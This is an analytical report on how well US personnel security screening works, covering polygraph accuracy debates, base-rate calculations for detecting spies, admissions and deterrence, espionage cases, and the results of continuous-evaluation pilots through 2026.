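The National Research Council based its estimates on 57 studies, 50 from laboratories and 7 from the field. In a typical laboratory study, some volunteers commit a mock crime and examiners then test them along with innocent volunteers. Four studies simulated screening by asking general questions afterwards, but the guilty volunteers were still lying about a specific recent act.

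Examiners can choose how suspicious a chart must look before someone fails. A strict setting catches more liars but also fails more truthful people. The accuracy index (A) summarises a test's performance across all possible settings. It is the area under the curve of sensitivity plotted against the false positive rate, and it runs from 0.5 for chance to 1.0 for perfect accuracy. A is also the probability that a randomly chosen liar's chart looks more deceptive than a randomly chosen truthful person's.

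The laboratory studies provided 52 sets of results from 3,099 examinations. According to the National Research Council, their median accuracy index was 0.86, and the middle half of the values lay between 0.81 and 0.91. The seven field studies, with 582 examinations, had a median of 0.89. With so few field studies, the difference between the medians could easily be due to chance.

Results varied widely between studies. In studies where about 10% of truthful people failed, examiners caught anywhere from 43% to 100% of the liars. Small samples explain some of this variation, since half the laboratory data sets had no more than about 48 people, but the council thought there were real differences too. It had little success in finding their causes, so it is hard for any agency to know where in the range its own programme would fall.

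The council concluded that specific-incident tests distinguish lies from truth "at rates well above chance, though well below perfection", at least for people with no training in beating them. It also thought the published accuracy figures were probably too high. New medical tests usually perform worse in ordinary clinics than in the first trials, because ordinary patients are more varied and technicians are less careful. Laboratory polygraph studies have similar advantages to those early trials, with uniform conditions, skilled examiners and questions about an event from minutes or hours earlier. In field studies, examiners often knew the evidence against the suspect, which could have influenced how they ran the test and read the charts.

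Many examiners believe that laboratory studies understate accuracy because volunteers have little to lose, while a real criminal has far more reason to react to the relevant questions. But an innocent suspect also has more reason to react to them, and the council found no good evidence about which effect is larger.

### Why screening is harder

The National Research Council expected polygraph screening to be less accurate than specific-incident testing, however carefully examiners explain the questions, because screening questions are more ambiguous. A suspect knows what it means to be asked whether he took a file home yesterday, but an employee may not be sure what is covered when asked whether she has ever mishandled classified information. She might remember briefly leaving her desk without locking the screen and wonder whether that counts, while another employee with the same lapse might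 not think of it at all. Neither is a spy, but they could give the same answer and react quite differently.

The ambiguity also makes it hard to measure accuracy. Researchers can find out whether someone took a file, but it is much harder to show that a person has never passed on a secret. The council found that agencies had no stable criteria for a correct result. It was unclear whether they judged the test by how well it caught major violations or by how many small admissions it brought out. Agencies also did not keep their data in a form that would let anyone calculate the accuracy of their programmes.

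The few studies of screening have serious flaws. One tested the Test for Espionage and Sabotage, the format the Department of Energy used on its employees. It reported an accuracy index of 0.90, with examiners catching about 85% of the liars and failing about 22% of the truthful volunteers. However, the liars had instructions to confess as soon as the examiner challenged them. If a volunteer who failed didn't confess, the examiner knew the result was wrong and could look for another explanation of the reactions. When examiners found one, researchers sometimes dropped the volunteer from the study. Nobody looked for reasons to drop volunteers whom the examiner had correctly failed, so the procedure made the test appear more accurate than it was.

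Two small pilot studies of pre-employment testing found accuracy in the bottom quarter of the results the council analysed. In another experiment, examiners missed 66% of the guilty volunteers.

The council found only one study that reported results from real screening. It covered 769 examinations of applicants for security jobs at Atlanta's airport between 1995 and 1997, with questions about convictions, bankruptcy and recent marijuana use. The study had an accuracy index of 0.81 but did not meet the council's minimum standards. The examiners judged the charts by overall impression, using an older format that even Don Grubin, the psychiatrist who defended polygraphs in the CREST debate, thinks nobody should use. An applicant's reaction to a question about bankruptcy is also weak evidence of how a spy would react to a question about spying.

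*A Comparative Analysis of Polygraph with Other Screening and Diagnostic Tools* (Crewson, 2003), written for the Defense Department's polygraph school, reviewed two field studies of screening and 37 field reports on specific issues. Average sensitivity was 59% for screening and 92% for specific issues, and the false positive rates were 10% and 17%. The lower sensitivity for screening is what we would expect from the National Research Council's argument, but it comes from only two studies, which averaged 467 people each and almost certainly included too few spies to show how well the test detects them. Crewson also did not assess the quality of the research.

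In several screening experiments, examiners could often tell that a volunteer was lying but not which question the lie concerned, though other studies had better results. If examiners can't reliably tell which answer was the lie, they may follow a suspicious chart by questioning someone at length about the wrong subject and accepting an innocent explanation. Aldrich Ames's examiner accepted an innocent explanation in 1986. Even if it had been true, Ames could still have been lying in answer to another question.

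Pre-employment tests also rely on the doubtful assumption that past misconduct predicts future spying. The National Research Council found neither a plausible theory linking the two nor evidence of a link.

It also found "essentially no evidence" on incremental validity, which is whether the polygraph improves on the predictions an agency can already make by other methods. A test can be accurate on its own and still add nothing if it flags the same people as the background investigation. In Carney's study, 46 CIA cases relied on evidence from a polygraph examination. These cases don't show whether the polygraph improves predictions, because people also make admissions under questioning, and the study did not test whether the charts added anything to the interview.

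### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The National Research Council illustrated these accuracy figures with a hypothetical test of 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. It assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, higher than it thought screening could achieve. The first three columns below are from its calculation, and the last two are calculated from those.

| Setting | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Innocent people who fail | Chance that someone who fails is a spy | Chance that someone who passes is a spy |
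|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | about 1 in 200 | about 1 in 4,200 |
| Lenient | 2 | 8 | 39 | about 1 in 20 | about 1 in 1,245 |

At the strict setting, the agency would have to investigate about 200 people for each spy it caught. When a medical screening test is this imprecise, doctors can usually follow it with a more accurate one. The council pointed out that the polygraph has no such follow-up test, so investigators would have to rely on interviews and records.

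The lenient setting clears nearly all the innocent employees and gives the right result for more than 99.5% of the people tested, but it misses eight of the ten spies. When spies are this rare, a test can have a high percentage of correct results and still miss most of the spies.

Before the test, each employee has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a spy. Passing at the strict setting reduces that to 2 in 8,394, or about 1 in 4,200. Passing at the lenient setting reduces it only to 8 in 9,959, or about 1 in 1,245, which makes the employee only about 20% less likely to be a spy than an untested employee.

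At the time of the review, few people failed the screening programmes run by the Department of Energy, the Defense Department and the FBI. The council inferred that they were missing most of the people who lied. If so, the lenient row of the table is a better guide to what a pass meant in these programmes than the strict row.

The same figures show how much a pass should reassure investigators who already suspect someone. If they think there is an even chance that a colleague is a spy, a pass at the strict setting lowers that chance to about 19%. A pass at the lenient setting lowers it only to about 45%, so they should continue investigating almost as before. Ames's investigators, however, became less suspicious after he passed in 1991.

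With a less accurate test, more innocent employees would fail for the same number of spies caught. If the index were 0.80, catching eight of the ten spies would mean failing roughly 3,600 innocent employees instead of about 1,600. This estimate assumes that the scores of liars and truthful people follow bell curves of equal width. The National Research Council thought the available evidence could not support a precise figure for real screening, so the true number of innocent employees who fail could be lower or higher.

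The council concluded that polygraph testing was not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on in screening employees, even if it helps deter people and draw out admissions.

### The dispute since 2003

The American Polygraph Association, the main professional body for examiners, responded partly by requiring its members, from 2012, to use methods with published support. It commissioned Gougler, Nelson and colleagues to find out which methods qualified. Their *Meta-Analytic Survey of Criterion Accuracy of Validated Polygraph Techniques* (2011) included 38 studies, covering 3,723 examinations, and identified 14 combinations of questioning and scoring that met the association's standards. Average accuracy was roughly 85% to 89%, depending on the type of test.

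The association required specific-incident methods to be at least 80% accurate for use in investigations and 90% for use as evidence. Near the end of the survey, its board set a much lower standard for screening methods, which only had to be significantly more accurate than chance. A test can meet that standard and still miss most spies, or fail thousands of innocent people for every spy it catches.

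In 2021, Honts and colleagues published a larger analysis that combined 138 sets of results and 11,053 decisions. Of those sets, 43% had appeared too late for the National Research Council to use. Their main measure was the correlation between whether people were lying and what the test showed, with an inconclusive result counted as halfway between right and wrong. The average correlation was 0.69, which they converted to an approximate accuracy index of 0.91. They also argue that the studies used too many different scoring rules to be combined into a single accuracy curve.

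Iacono and Ben-Shakhar (2019), in *Current Status of Forensic Lie Detection with the Comparison Question Technique*, had reviewed much of the same recent research and reached a very different conclusion. They accept the National Research Council's finding that the test performs better than chance, but argue that its error rate is still unknown and that the quality of the research has changed little. They also say supporters have misrepresented the council's report by citing it as proof of 90% accuracy.

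The two sides disagree much less about the average result of published studies than about whether it applies to real examinations. Honts and colleagues' index of 0.91 is close to the council's 0.86 and 0.89. But the council treated its figures as overestimates, while Honts and colleagues regard theirs as conservative because they included studies that earlier reviewers had rejected as substandard.

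The way researchers choose field cases is central to this disagreement. To check a polygraph result, they need to know who was guilty, and they usually rely on a confession. But examiners tend to seek confessions from people who have just failed. When a guilty person passes, nobody confesses, and an innocent person who fails probably won't confess either, so the studies leave out both kinds of error.

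Iacono has argued that this process could make even a worthless test look accurate. In an invented example, police have 80 cases, each with one guilty and one innocent suspect. The examiner picks one suspect at random to test first and decides each result by tossing a coin. If the first suspect fails, the examiner questions him and never tests the second. If the first suspect passes, the examiner tests the second and questions him if he fails. Half of the guilty suspects who fail then confess, and innocent suspects never do.

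- In 40 cases the guilty suspect goes first. He fails in 20 of them and confesses in 10.
- In the other 40 cases the innocent suspect goes first. He passes in 20, the guilty suspect then fails in 10 of those, and 5 confess.

A researcher who studies only the cases with confessions will find 15 guilty suspects who failed and 5 innocent ones who passed. All 20 results are correct, although the examiner got half of the 120 tests wrong.

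Honts and Thurber (2019) replied in *Analyzing Iacono's Thought Experiment* that Iacono appears to have started from the conclusion he wanted and worked backwards to the assumptions. Honts and colleagues add that no data support the scenario. They also cite two field studies that established guilt without confessions, by testing pairs of people and using an algorithm to work out who was lying. The correlations in these studies were 0.72 and 0.80, compared with an average of 0.71 across field studies. This is useful evidence against a large bias, but it comes from only two studies and critics dispute the method.

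They also make a weaker argument from the 42 peer-reviewed field studies. In every one, more guilty people than innocent people failed, and they ask whether all 42 could really be wrong. But if most of the studies selected cases by confession, those studies would tend to err in the same direction, so their agreement would prove little. Gougler and colleagues, writing for the profession's own association, accepted that confirmed cases are more likely to contain correct results. One study in their survey relied entirely on confessions and reported almost perfect accuracy.

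The same problem affects the claim that tests work better when more is at stake. Honts and colleagues report a correlation of 0.76 in field studies and 0.64 in experiments, and attribute the difference to motivation, but it could also reflect how cases were selected. In the experiments, researchers knew who was guilty without needing a confession. When Honts and colleagues analysed these separately, volunteers with something to gain or lose were not significantly easier to classify than those without (0.66 against 0.61).

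The experiments make it very likely that the test is better than chance, because a confession bias cannot explain their results. For specific incidents, the evidence suggests that the test is clearly informative but makes frequent mistakes. Its error rate in real investigations is uncertain, but most of the known biases would make the published averages understate it.

Financial and professional interests are also some reason for caution. Honts and Handler are licensed examiners who also testify as expert witnesses. Handler edits the polygraph association's journal and served on the committee responsible for the association's survey. Honts and colleagues point out that researchers on both sides of the dispute testify as experts in court.

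### What the dispute means for screening

The meta-analysis by Honts and colleagues excluded broad pre-employment screening tests, so it can't show how well they work. Applying its results to screening is apparently a common mistake. In the CREST debate, Vrij complained that practitioners defend much vaguer tests by quoting accuracy rates of 80% to 90% from specific-incident tests. He was talking mainly about testing sex offenders, but the same objection applies to asking employees general questions about their conduct. Grubin defended the polygraph largely by citing the information people disclose during testing. He also said that the National Research Council had reported accuracy of 80% to 90% for single-issue tests, but the council had warned that its accuracy index can't be read as a percentage of correct results.

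Even if polygraph screening were as accurate as supporters say the test is when investigating specific incidents, far more innocent people than spies would still fail. The table applies several published accuracy estimates to the same group of 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies. Fractions of a spy are averages over many such groups.

| Estimate | Spies who fail | Innocent people who fail | Chance that someone who fails is a spy | Chance that someone who passes is a spy |
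|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honts and colleagues, all studies combined | 8.8 | about 1,570 | about 1 in 180 | about 1 in 7,000 |
| Test for Espionage and Sabotage, laboratory study | 8.5 | about 2,200 | about 1 in 260 | about 1 in 5,200 |
| Crewson, two field studies of screening | 5.9 | about 1,000 | about 1 in 170 | about 1 in 2,200 |

In all three rows, more than 99% of the people who fail are innocent. The estimates differ more in how much a pass lowers the chance that someone is a spy. In the first row, a pass lowers it to about a seventh of its original level, so an agency that accepts that estimate could reasonably treat a pass as substantial reassurance. In the last row, a pass lowers it only to a little under half, and about four of the agency's ten spies pass.

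None of these calculations allows for deliberate attempts to defeat the test. The National Research Council thought such attempts might reduce accuracy, especially when a foreign intelligence service helps the examinee. It asked federal agencies for classified research on the subject and received none. Honts and colleagues agree that the comparison question test has been vulnerable in experiments, but say the evidence from real examinations is only anecdotal. Nobody knows whether Ana Montes would have failed her polygraph without the coaching she said the Cubans gave her. If coaching works, a pass is least reliable for professionally trained spies, whom agencies most want to catch.

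## What does the polygraph achieve through admissions and deterrence?

A polygraph examination can be useful even if the examiner misreads the charts. People who expect the machine to expose them may admit to things they left off their forms. Others may follow the rules more carefully, or not apply at all, because they know they will be tested. An internal report by SECOM, the US intelligence agencies' security committee, gave examples of people who had passed a conventional investigation but whose abuses of trust came out only during a polygraph examination. But the report's "sole objective" was to show that testing works, so it can't be used to estimate how often testing fails.

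### Admissions by CIA applicants

Carney's team re-examined 177 cases because the applicants' questionnaires and ordinary interviews had not given solid evidence of a problem. A polygraph examination supplied that evidence in 46 of the 79 CIA cases in the group.

In 20 of those 46 polygraph cases (43%), the applicant was refused or resigned over security issues, compared with 25 of the other 131 cases (19%). Carney counted the applicants themselves as the source in the polygraph cases, so these figures mainly measure what applicants said, not how well examiners read charts.

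People also seem to have been franker during the polygraph. Among the refused applicants, the seriousness of what came out in the examination matched what other sources showed in 88.2% of cases, compared with only 6.7% for the questionnaire and ordinary interview. The 88.2% probably represents 15 of 17 people, since only 20 refusals depended on the polygraph. Investigators also seem to have used other sources to verify what came out in the polygraph, which would make a match more likely.

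These results show that the CIA learned important things during polygraph examinations that applicants had held back earlier. Without the polygraph, some of the 20 might still have been denied clearances, because investigators could have found their problems another way.

### Admissions by Defense Department staff

The Department of Defense's *Annual Polygraph Report to Congress Fiscal Year 1999* gives results for service members, civilian employees and contractors who took screening polygraphs about spying, sabotage, foreign contacts and the handling of secrets. The table also includes figures from the *Fiscal Year 2000* and *Fiscal Year 2001* editions. The 2002 figures come from Jones's *Failing a Polygraph and Keeping Your Job*, a guide on a job board for people with clearances. She writes that the department has published nothing comparable since. None of the figures include the NSA or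 the National Reconnaissance Office.

| Fiscal year | People tested | Reacted or gave significant information | Favourable decision | Still open | Access denied or withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 8,289 | 201 | 187 | 13 | 1 |
| 2000 | 7,890 | 202 | 194 | 8 | 0 |
| 2001 | 8,784 | 290 | 271 | 19 | 0 |
| 2002 | 8,512 | 267 | 247 | 20 | 0 |

About 3% of the tests turned up something, and only one person had lost access as a result by the time of the reports. The count of one may be slightly low, because the 1999 report gives examples of two people who were refused a clearance or access.

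Most of the admissions concerned unauthorised foreign contacts or classified material taken home. Many were minor. A courier, for example, had left classified papers in the boot of her car while she ate lunch. One man worried about what he had done when his aircraft nearly crashed, but his commanders found that he had followed the rules.

A few cases were much more serious. One contractor surrendered Top Secret material, and a search of his home found more. Another person had given restricted technology to a foreign country before obtaining an export licence. A third had slanted reports about a country he sympathised with, and said he wanted to defect to Cuba. But nobody in the three reports' screening examples confessed to working for a foreign intelligence service.

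The department wrote that security staff had already interviewed and investigated everyone in its examples without learning any of this. That is good evidence that the examinations produced new information, though the department chose the examples to show Congress that the programme was useful.

In the first three years, at least 687 of the 693 people in the table's third column had admitted something, and 642 of them then satisfied the examiner in further testing. An admission therefore usually ended the examiner's concern. This is reasonable if the admission explains the reaction, but a spy could admit a minor lapse to hide a worse cause. Aldrich Ames passed in 1986 after giving his examiner harmless explanations.

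A later study for the Department of Defense (2011) included the NSA, which could ask broader questions than the department's other agencies, including whether applicants had lied on their forms. In five months, NSA examiners obtained 1,555 admissions, a rate of 20.7%, compared with about 12% elsewhere in the department. Of the NSA admissions, 1,470 concerned general suitability for the job and 85 concerned counterintelligence. If each admission came from a different test, about 1 test in 90 produced a counterintelligence admission. The study did not report how serious the counterintelligence admissions were.

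The NSA said that its main reason for denying clearances was generally undetected crime. The polygraph has a clear advantage over record checks here, because police files don't include crimes the police never heard about. But undetected crimes may not predict espionage, and the evidence that recorded offences do is weak. The official who commissioned the study had also ruled out questioning the polygraph's value, and the study's three-person team included a career examiner and a former manager of the department's polygraph programme.

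### Nicholson and Shriver

Harold Nicholson, a CIA officer, was taking money from Russian intelligence by June 1994. In October 1995 he took two polygraph exams for a routine security update. A computer analysis put the probability of deception at 0.97 on questions about hidden involvement with a foreign intelligence service. The FBI says these answers first brought him under suspicion, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The Thankless Task of Catching a Spy*. At a third exam, in December, the examiner thought he was trying to manipulate the test by breathing deeply during the comparison questions, which can make a person look more truthful.

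Investigators then compared Nicholson's travel with his bank records and found that he went abroad about twice a year and that unexplained money reached his accounts around the time of each trip. In June 1996 they followed him in Singapore and saw him get into a Russian embassy car. The FBI arrested him that November.

Nicholson is not known to have admitted anything during the tests, so his case supports reading the charts more than the argument from admissions. It also shows how an agency can use an imperfect test well. The figure of 0.97 was not the chance that he was a spy. If the program assumed that lying and telling the truth were equally likely beforehand, the same result would raise an employee's chance of being a spy from 1 in 1,000 to only about 3%. That is far too low to justify dismissal but high enough to justify checking the employee's bank records.

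Glenn Shriver's case is weaker evidence. Chinese intelligence officers paid him more than $70,000 while he applied for jobs at the State Department and the CIA, according to the Department of Justice's *Michigan Man Pleads Guilty to Attempting to Spy*. He hid these contacts on his CIA questionnaire and lied about them again in his final screening interviews in 2010. He later received a four-year sentence.

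Accounts differ on how the CIA found Shriver out. Newsweek's *China Checkers* (2017) reports that CIA investigators had begun to suspect him, and that he became so nervous during his polygraph that he withdrew his application and practically ran from the room. Washingtonian's *Mole-in-Training* (2012) reports that the final screenings were "a sham" because officials already knew about his Chinese contacts. One official told the magazine that the normal background investigation had not revealed those contacts. According to the article, the likely source was an intercepted message, an informant in China or a defector.

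In both accounts, the suspicion came before the test, so the polygraph at most confirmed it. The screenings did give prosecutors false statements by Shriver to use in their first charges. The main breakthrough came after his arrest, when he described his dealings with the Chinese in detail under questioning by an FBI agent. His case can't show whether his nervousness at the polygraph would have exposed him if nobody had already suspected him.

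### Would a dummy machine work as well?

The National Research Council accepted that people make admissions during polygraph examinations, but found only anecdotal evidence of this and no study that directly measured the value of the admissions. It also found no evidence that a real polygraph produces more admissions than a "bogus pipeline", in which an examiner questions people attached to an inert machine they believe is a polygraph.

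Researchers could randomly divide similar applicants into three groups and ask them all the same questions for the same length of time. The first group would have an ordinary interview, the second would be attached to a dummy machine, and the third would be attached to a real polygraph. Examiners in the second group could be shown charts recorded from other people, so that they too believed the machine was working. Researchers would then check the admissions against other evidence, since people under pressure sometimes exaggerate.

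Suppose 8% of the first group admitted something serious, 19% of the second and 20% of the third. Believing in the machine would then account for 11 of the 12 extra percentage points, and the measurements for one. If the second group's figure were 9% instead, nearly all the increase would come from the measurements.

A real polygraph could draw more admissions than a dummy by showing examiners which topic to press. But experiments have given conflicting results on whether examiners can tell which question a person lied about, so this advantage may be small. The CIA and Defense Department figures can't show whether a real polygraph works better than a dummy, because everyone in them took a real test. They also don't separate the effect of the machine from that of another long interview with a skilled questioner.

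Agencies couldn't switch to dummy machines, because the secret would eventually get out, but the comparison would show what produces the benefit. If most of it comes from careful questioning, agencies could get some of it without the polygraph and without treating innocent people's reactions as signs of guilt.

### Can deterrence survive knowledge of the error rates?

The Defense Department has long cited deterrence to justify polygraph screening. *Department of Defense Polygraph Program* (Jacobson, 1987), its report to Congress for fiscal year 1986, presented the test as useful, particularly as a deterrent. Because deterrence depends on what people believe about the test, the National Research Council expected evidence of low accuracy to weaken the effect in the long run.

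How much deterrence weakens depends on what people learn about the test. If employees thought the results were random, the test would give them no reason to behave better, because offending would not make them more likely to fail. In the National Research Council's lenient example, 20% of spies fail, compared with 0.4% of innocent people. A potential spy who knew these figures would still face a substantial extra risk, although he would be more likely to pass than fail.

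Deterrence depends as much on the consequences of failing as on the chance of it. Under federal rules, adjudicators can't take adverse action based solely on polygraph charts, although Jones notes that the Defense Department may still deny access to particularly sensitive information. An employee who knows this has a good reason to admit nothing. Applicants have more to lose, since Sullivan (2017) writes in *CIA and the Polygraph* that those applying to intelligence agencies very rarely get a clearance without successfully completing the polygraph process. Deterrence is therefore probably stronger before hiring than after.

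Individual cases give mixed evidence of deterrence. One man in the fiscal year 2000 report kept about 200 pages of classified material for about a year, then destroyed them at his home the day before his test because he was anxious about it. Nicholson spied even though he must have known that the CIA retested its officers, and Shriver went ahead with his application to an agency well known for using polygraphs.

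Publishing the error rates does not seem to have stopped people from making admissions. According to NSA figures, examiners were still obtaining large numbers of them seven years or more after the National Research Council's review. Most employees have probably never read the review. Foreign intelligence services have more reason to study the test and can coach their recruits, so deterrence probably lasts longest among people with minor lapses to hide and is weakest among trained spies.

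### Relaxing other safeguards after a pass

The National Research Council's greater worry was that security officials would overestimate the polygraph. Officials who do may relax other precautions for people who have passed, as Ames's investigators did in 1991, or spend money on polygraphs when it would do more good elsewhere. The council was less worried about employees overestimating the test, since that may lead them to behave better or admit more.

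Relaxing other safeguards because of the polygraph could leave an agency worse off than if it had never used the test. Suppose an agency has 10 spies and its other safeguards would catch 5 of them. It then adds a polygraph that catches 2. If the other safeguards still catch half of the remaining 8, the total rises to 6. But if officials trust the results and check less, and the other safeguards catch only 30% of the 8, the total falls to an average of 4.4. In this example, the polygraph reduces the number of spies caught if the other safeguards catch fewer than 37.5% of those who pass it.

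Agencies can also rely too much on the polygraph when someone doesn't pass. The 2011 Department of Defense study looked at employees who already had access and had admitted nothing, but whose polygraph results remained unresolved. Those at the department's intelligence agencies generally kept their access under a conditional clearance. Months often passed between tests, and most of the files showed little investigation beyond interviews. The study found no sign that agencies were monitoring these employees' computer use.

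Keeping people with unresolved polygraph results at work is usually fair, because nearly all of them are innocent. But repeating the same test is a poor substitute for checking computer logs or bank records, which could provide separate evidence without ending anyone's career. The department's main clearance database made such checks harder because it had fields only for successful polygraphs, so an adjudicator elsewhere could see who had passed but not whose results were unresolved.

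## Do continuous checks catch risk that develops after clearance?

Aldrich Ames took on his divorce debts eight months after a background investigation had found no serious problem. Under the old system, a change like that could go unnoticed for years. According to *The Evolution of the Automated Continuous Evaluation System (ACES) for Personnel Security* (Herbig, Zimmerman and Chandler, 2013), the Defense Department reinvestigated people with Top Secret clearances every five years and those with Secret clearances every ten, and typically collected nothing about them in between. Continuous evaluation is meant to fill this gap by automatically searching records on people who already hold clearances.

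Money problems often begin after clearance. More than 80,000 Defense Department employees and contractors with clearances owed federal taxes in June 2012, according to *Enhanced continuous evaluation of Army personnel planned* (Kowal, 2015). About 31% already owed money when they received their clearances, so the other 69% presumably fell behind later.

### How a record becomes an alert

PERSEREC spent about twenty years developing ACES, the system used in the early pilots. ACES takes a person's details, usually from the SF-86 questionnaire, and searches more than 40 government and commercial databases. It checks the results against thresholds that adjudicators and counterintelligence specialists helped set, and flags possible problems in a report, which usually goes to the office that decides on clearances.

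The databases contain records that other institutions keep for their own purposes. The Treasury, for example, holds reports of cash transactions above $10,000 at banks and casinos, and banks' reports of customers they suspect of money laundering. Other databases cover credit, arrests, court cases, unpaid child support and foreign travel. By February 2022 the Defense Department was running searches daily, monthly, quarterly or annually, depending on the source, according to DVIDS, a military news service.

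In a talk reported by Federal News Network (2017), Daniel Payne, then head of the Defense Security Service, described what happens after an alert. Staff first check that the record belongs to the right person, because public records often lack a date of birth or Social Security number. Adjudicators then judge how serious the matter is and whether it needs investigating. The employee may get a verbal reprimand or a warning letter, lose access to some data, or lose the clearance.

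An executive order quoted in the Federal Register (2014) defines continuous evaluation as "reviewing the background of an individual" who is already eligible for access. Separate insider threat programmes monitor what people do on their computers. In his talk, Payne described a company, which he did not name, that caught two employees downloading its intellectual property before they left for a competitor. Its engineers put the potential loss at about $5 billion in future sales. A search of credit and police records would not have shown the downloads.

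### What the pilots found

PERSEREC began its first large test in October 1998. Researchers took 18,000 people whom the Defense Department had recently investigated and counted how many had records in 15 databases that investigators did not routinely check. Banks had filed suspicious activity reports on three of them. Another 36 had not reported that the armed forces had discharged them for unsuitability. In three of the groups studied, 1.5% of people were at least $500 behind on child support.

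A second study, in 2000, compared ACES results with 11,065 completed reinvestigations. Herbig and colleagues report that ACES could have greatly reduced the number of cases needing fuller investigation with "practically no decrease" in the number of serious cases found. This supports using automated checks to decide whom to investigate. But PERSEREC was testing its own system, and reinvestigations had already uncovered the serious cases, so the study could not show what both methods had missed.

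The most widely quoted result comes from an Army pilot of ACES. In late 2013, after the Washington Navy Yard shooting, the president ordered a 120-day study of vetting, published as the Performance Accountability Council's *Suitability and Security Processes Review* (2014). According to ClearanceJobs' *OPM Releases Security Clearance Reform Report* (2014), the review said the pilot covered 3,370 Army service members, civilian employees and contractors, and found unreported derogatory information about 21.7% of them, or roughly 730 people. About 3% of the 3,370, or 100 people, had problems serious enough for the Army to suspend or revoke their clearances. GAO gave the same 3% figure in its 2014 report on revocations.

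According to Edwards (2016), in *FAS*, the Defense Department then expanded its pilots to about 100,000 people by April 2015. By September 2017, the pilots covered about 500,000 people, and Payne said that 48 of them had lost their clearances.

| Pilot | People checked | Outcome counted | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSEREC database match, begun 1998 | 18,000 | Suspicious activity report | 3 | 0.02% |
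| Same | 18,000 | Unreported discharge for unsuitability | 36 | 0.2% |
| Army pilot, reported 2014 | 3,370 | Unreported derogatory information | about 730 | 21.7% |
| Same | 3,370 | Clearance suspended or revoked | about 100 | 3% |
| Defense Department pilot, to September 2017 | about 500,000 | Clearance revoked | 48 | about 0.01% |

### Why the Army pilot removed so many more people

The Army pilot removed people from access at about 300 times the rate of the larger pilot. Several differences between the two pilots probably contributed to this gap, but the published figures don't show how much each one contributed.

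One difference is what each pilot counted. A commander can suspend someone's access within days, and the person may later get it back. A revocation is final and took about a year or more in the cases Fischer and Morgan studied. The Defense Department had been adding people gradually since 2014, so some who would eventually lose their clearances were probably still waiting for a decision when Payne spoke. His count of 48 also leaves out everyone who received a warning or lost only part of their access.

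The groups also differed in that the half a million people were more than a tenth of everyone with a clearance, while the 3,370 soldiers, civilians and contractors could easily have been unusual in age, rank or time since their last investigation. Kowal writes that the Defense Department planned to choose the next 100,000 people at random, which would give a better estimate for the whole workforce.

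The 21.7% figure is especially sensitive to the thresholds used. A rule that flags any unpaid tax would produce far more alerts for the same people than one that flags only debts in collection. "Derogatory information" can therefore include things that no adjudicator would act on. In the 1995 pilot of ordinary background investigations, three-quarters of the files contained something negative, but fewer than 1% led to refusal or revocation.

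The number of problems a search finds also depends on how many years it covers. Suppose 2% of employees develop a reportable problem each year, and all were last checked five years ago. The first search will find problems for about 10% of them, but each yearly search after that will find problems for only about 2%. A short pilot that searches everyone once will therefore look more productive than a permanent programme. This can't explain the whole gap, because the people in the larger pilot also had a first search.

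For comparison, the Defense Department's ordinary procedures revoked the clearances of just under 0.1% of its cleared workforce in fiscal year 1998. The Army pilot's rate was about 30 times the ordinary rate, though it included suspensions, and the larger pilot's was about a tenth of the ordinary rate. Neither pilot's rate is a good forecast of how many people a permanent system would remove.

### What it means to catch someone six years early

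Payne's strongest evidence was about timing. Among the 48, people with Secret clearances lost them because of information found, on average, six years and four months before their next reinvestigation was due. For people with Top Secret clearances, the information was found about a year and a half early.

Much of this lead comes from the length of the old intervals between checks. If problems occur at random times, a system that finds each one immediately will find it five years early on average in a ten-year cycle, and two and a half years early in a five-year cycle. The reported leads are not far from these figures. (Federal News Network gives the Secret interval as five years, but a lead of more than six years would then be impossible.) Continuous checks have a real benefit, because agencies no longer have to wait up to ten years to learn about an arrest, but the result does not show that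 the checks are unusually good at finding problems.

The comparison also assumes that nobody would have found the problem before the next reinvestigation. That is often wrong, especially for enlisted personnel, whose revocation cases in 1998 rarely began with a reinvestigation. If a commander would have heard about a soldier's arrest the following week, an automated alert speeds up discovery by a week rather than six years.

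The Performance Accountability Council's *QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q2)* (2026) includes a better measure, the share of alerts "not previously known from self or third-party reporting". Even that share includes some alerts about problems that would have been reported anyway.

### Alerts in 2025 and 2026

DCSA told a meeting in September 2026 that it had enrolled about 948,000 people from industry in continuous vetting, roughly a quarter of its total, according to Jamison (2026) in *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*. That implies about 3.8 million people overall. ClearanceJobs reported the industry figure from the same meeting as 984,000, so one of the two probably transposed the digits.

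The system produced about 1.13 new actionable alerts per 100 enrolled people in the last quarter of 2025, according to *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS* (2026), an article on a job site for cleared workers that draws on official reports. At that rate, there would be about 4.5 alerts per 100 people each year, and it would take nearly five years to reach the 21.7 per 100 found in the Army pilot. This fits the idea that the pilot mostly uncovered a backlog of old problems. The comparison is only suggestive, because one person can cause several alerts and the two figures may use different thresholds.

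Other official counts are much higher. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) handled more than 500,000 alerts in one quarter of 2026, with an average review time of 13 days. At a rate of 1.13 alerts per 100 people, DCSA's 3.8 million people would produce only about 43,000 a quarter, so DHS must be counting something much broader. DHS rated 92% of its alerts low risk, 6% medium and 2%, or about 10,000, high. These ratings don't show how many alerts were accurate, how many people were involved or how many of them lost their clearances.

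Following up alerts takes a lot of work. The Performance Accountability Council's *QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q3)* (2026) reports that DCSA's unfinished investigations rose from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 in the quarter that ended in June, and attributes the rise to an influx of alerts that needed resolving. The council's main report for the same quarter puts the figure at 121,000 but also cites alerts as one reason for the increase. Contractors complained at the September meeting that unresolved alerts, which may turn out to be harmless, had stopped some employees from moving to new jobs. DCSA said it had trouble contacting some of the people concerned.

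The Performance Accountability Council rated its own progress on managing risk as "Poor" in mid-2026, because delays in improving continuous vetting were limiting its effectiveness. By then, 54% of people in positions of public trust who don't handle secrets were enrolled, double the share nine months earlier. According to Biometric Update's *DHS's personnel vetting, clearance process still plagued by problems*, officials told the DHS inspector general that DCSA had originally planned to start offering them enrolment in October 2023.

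### What auditors know about effectiveness

GAO recommended in 2017 that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence develop measures of how well continuous evaluation performs. MeriTalk reported that the office agreed but put off the work until the programme was fully in place. GAO warned that the delay could leave Congress unable to judge whether the programme worked.

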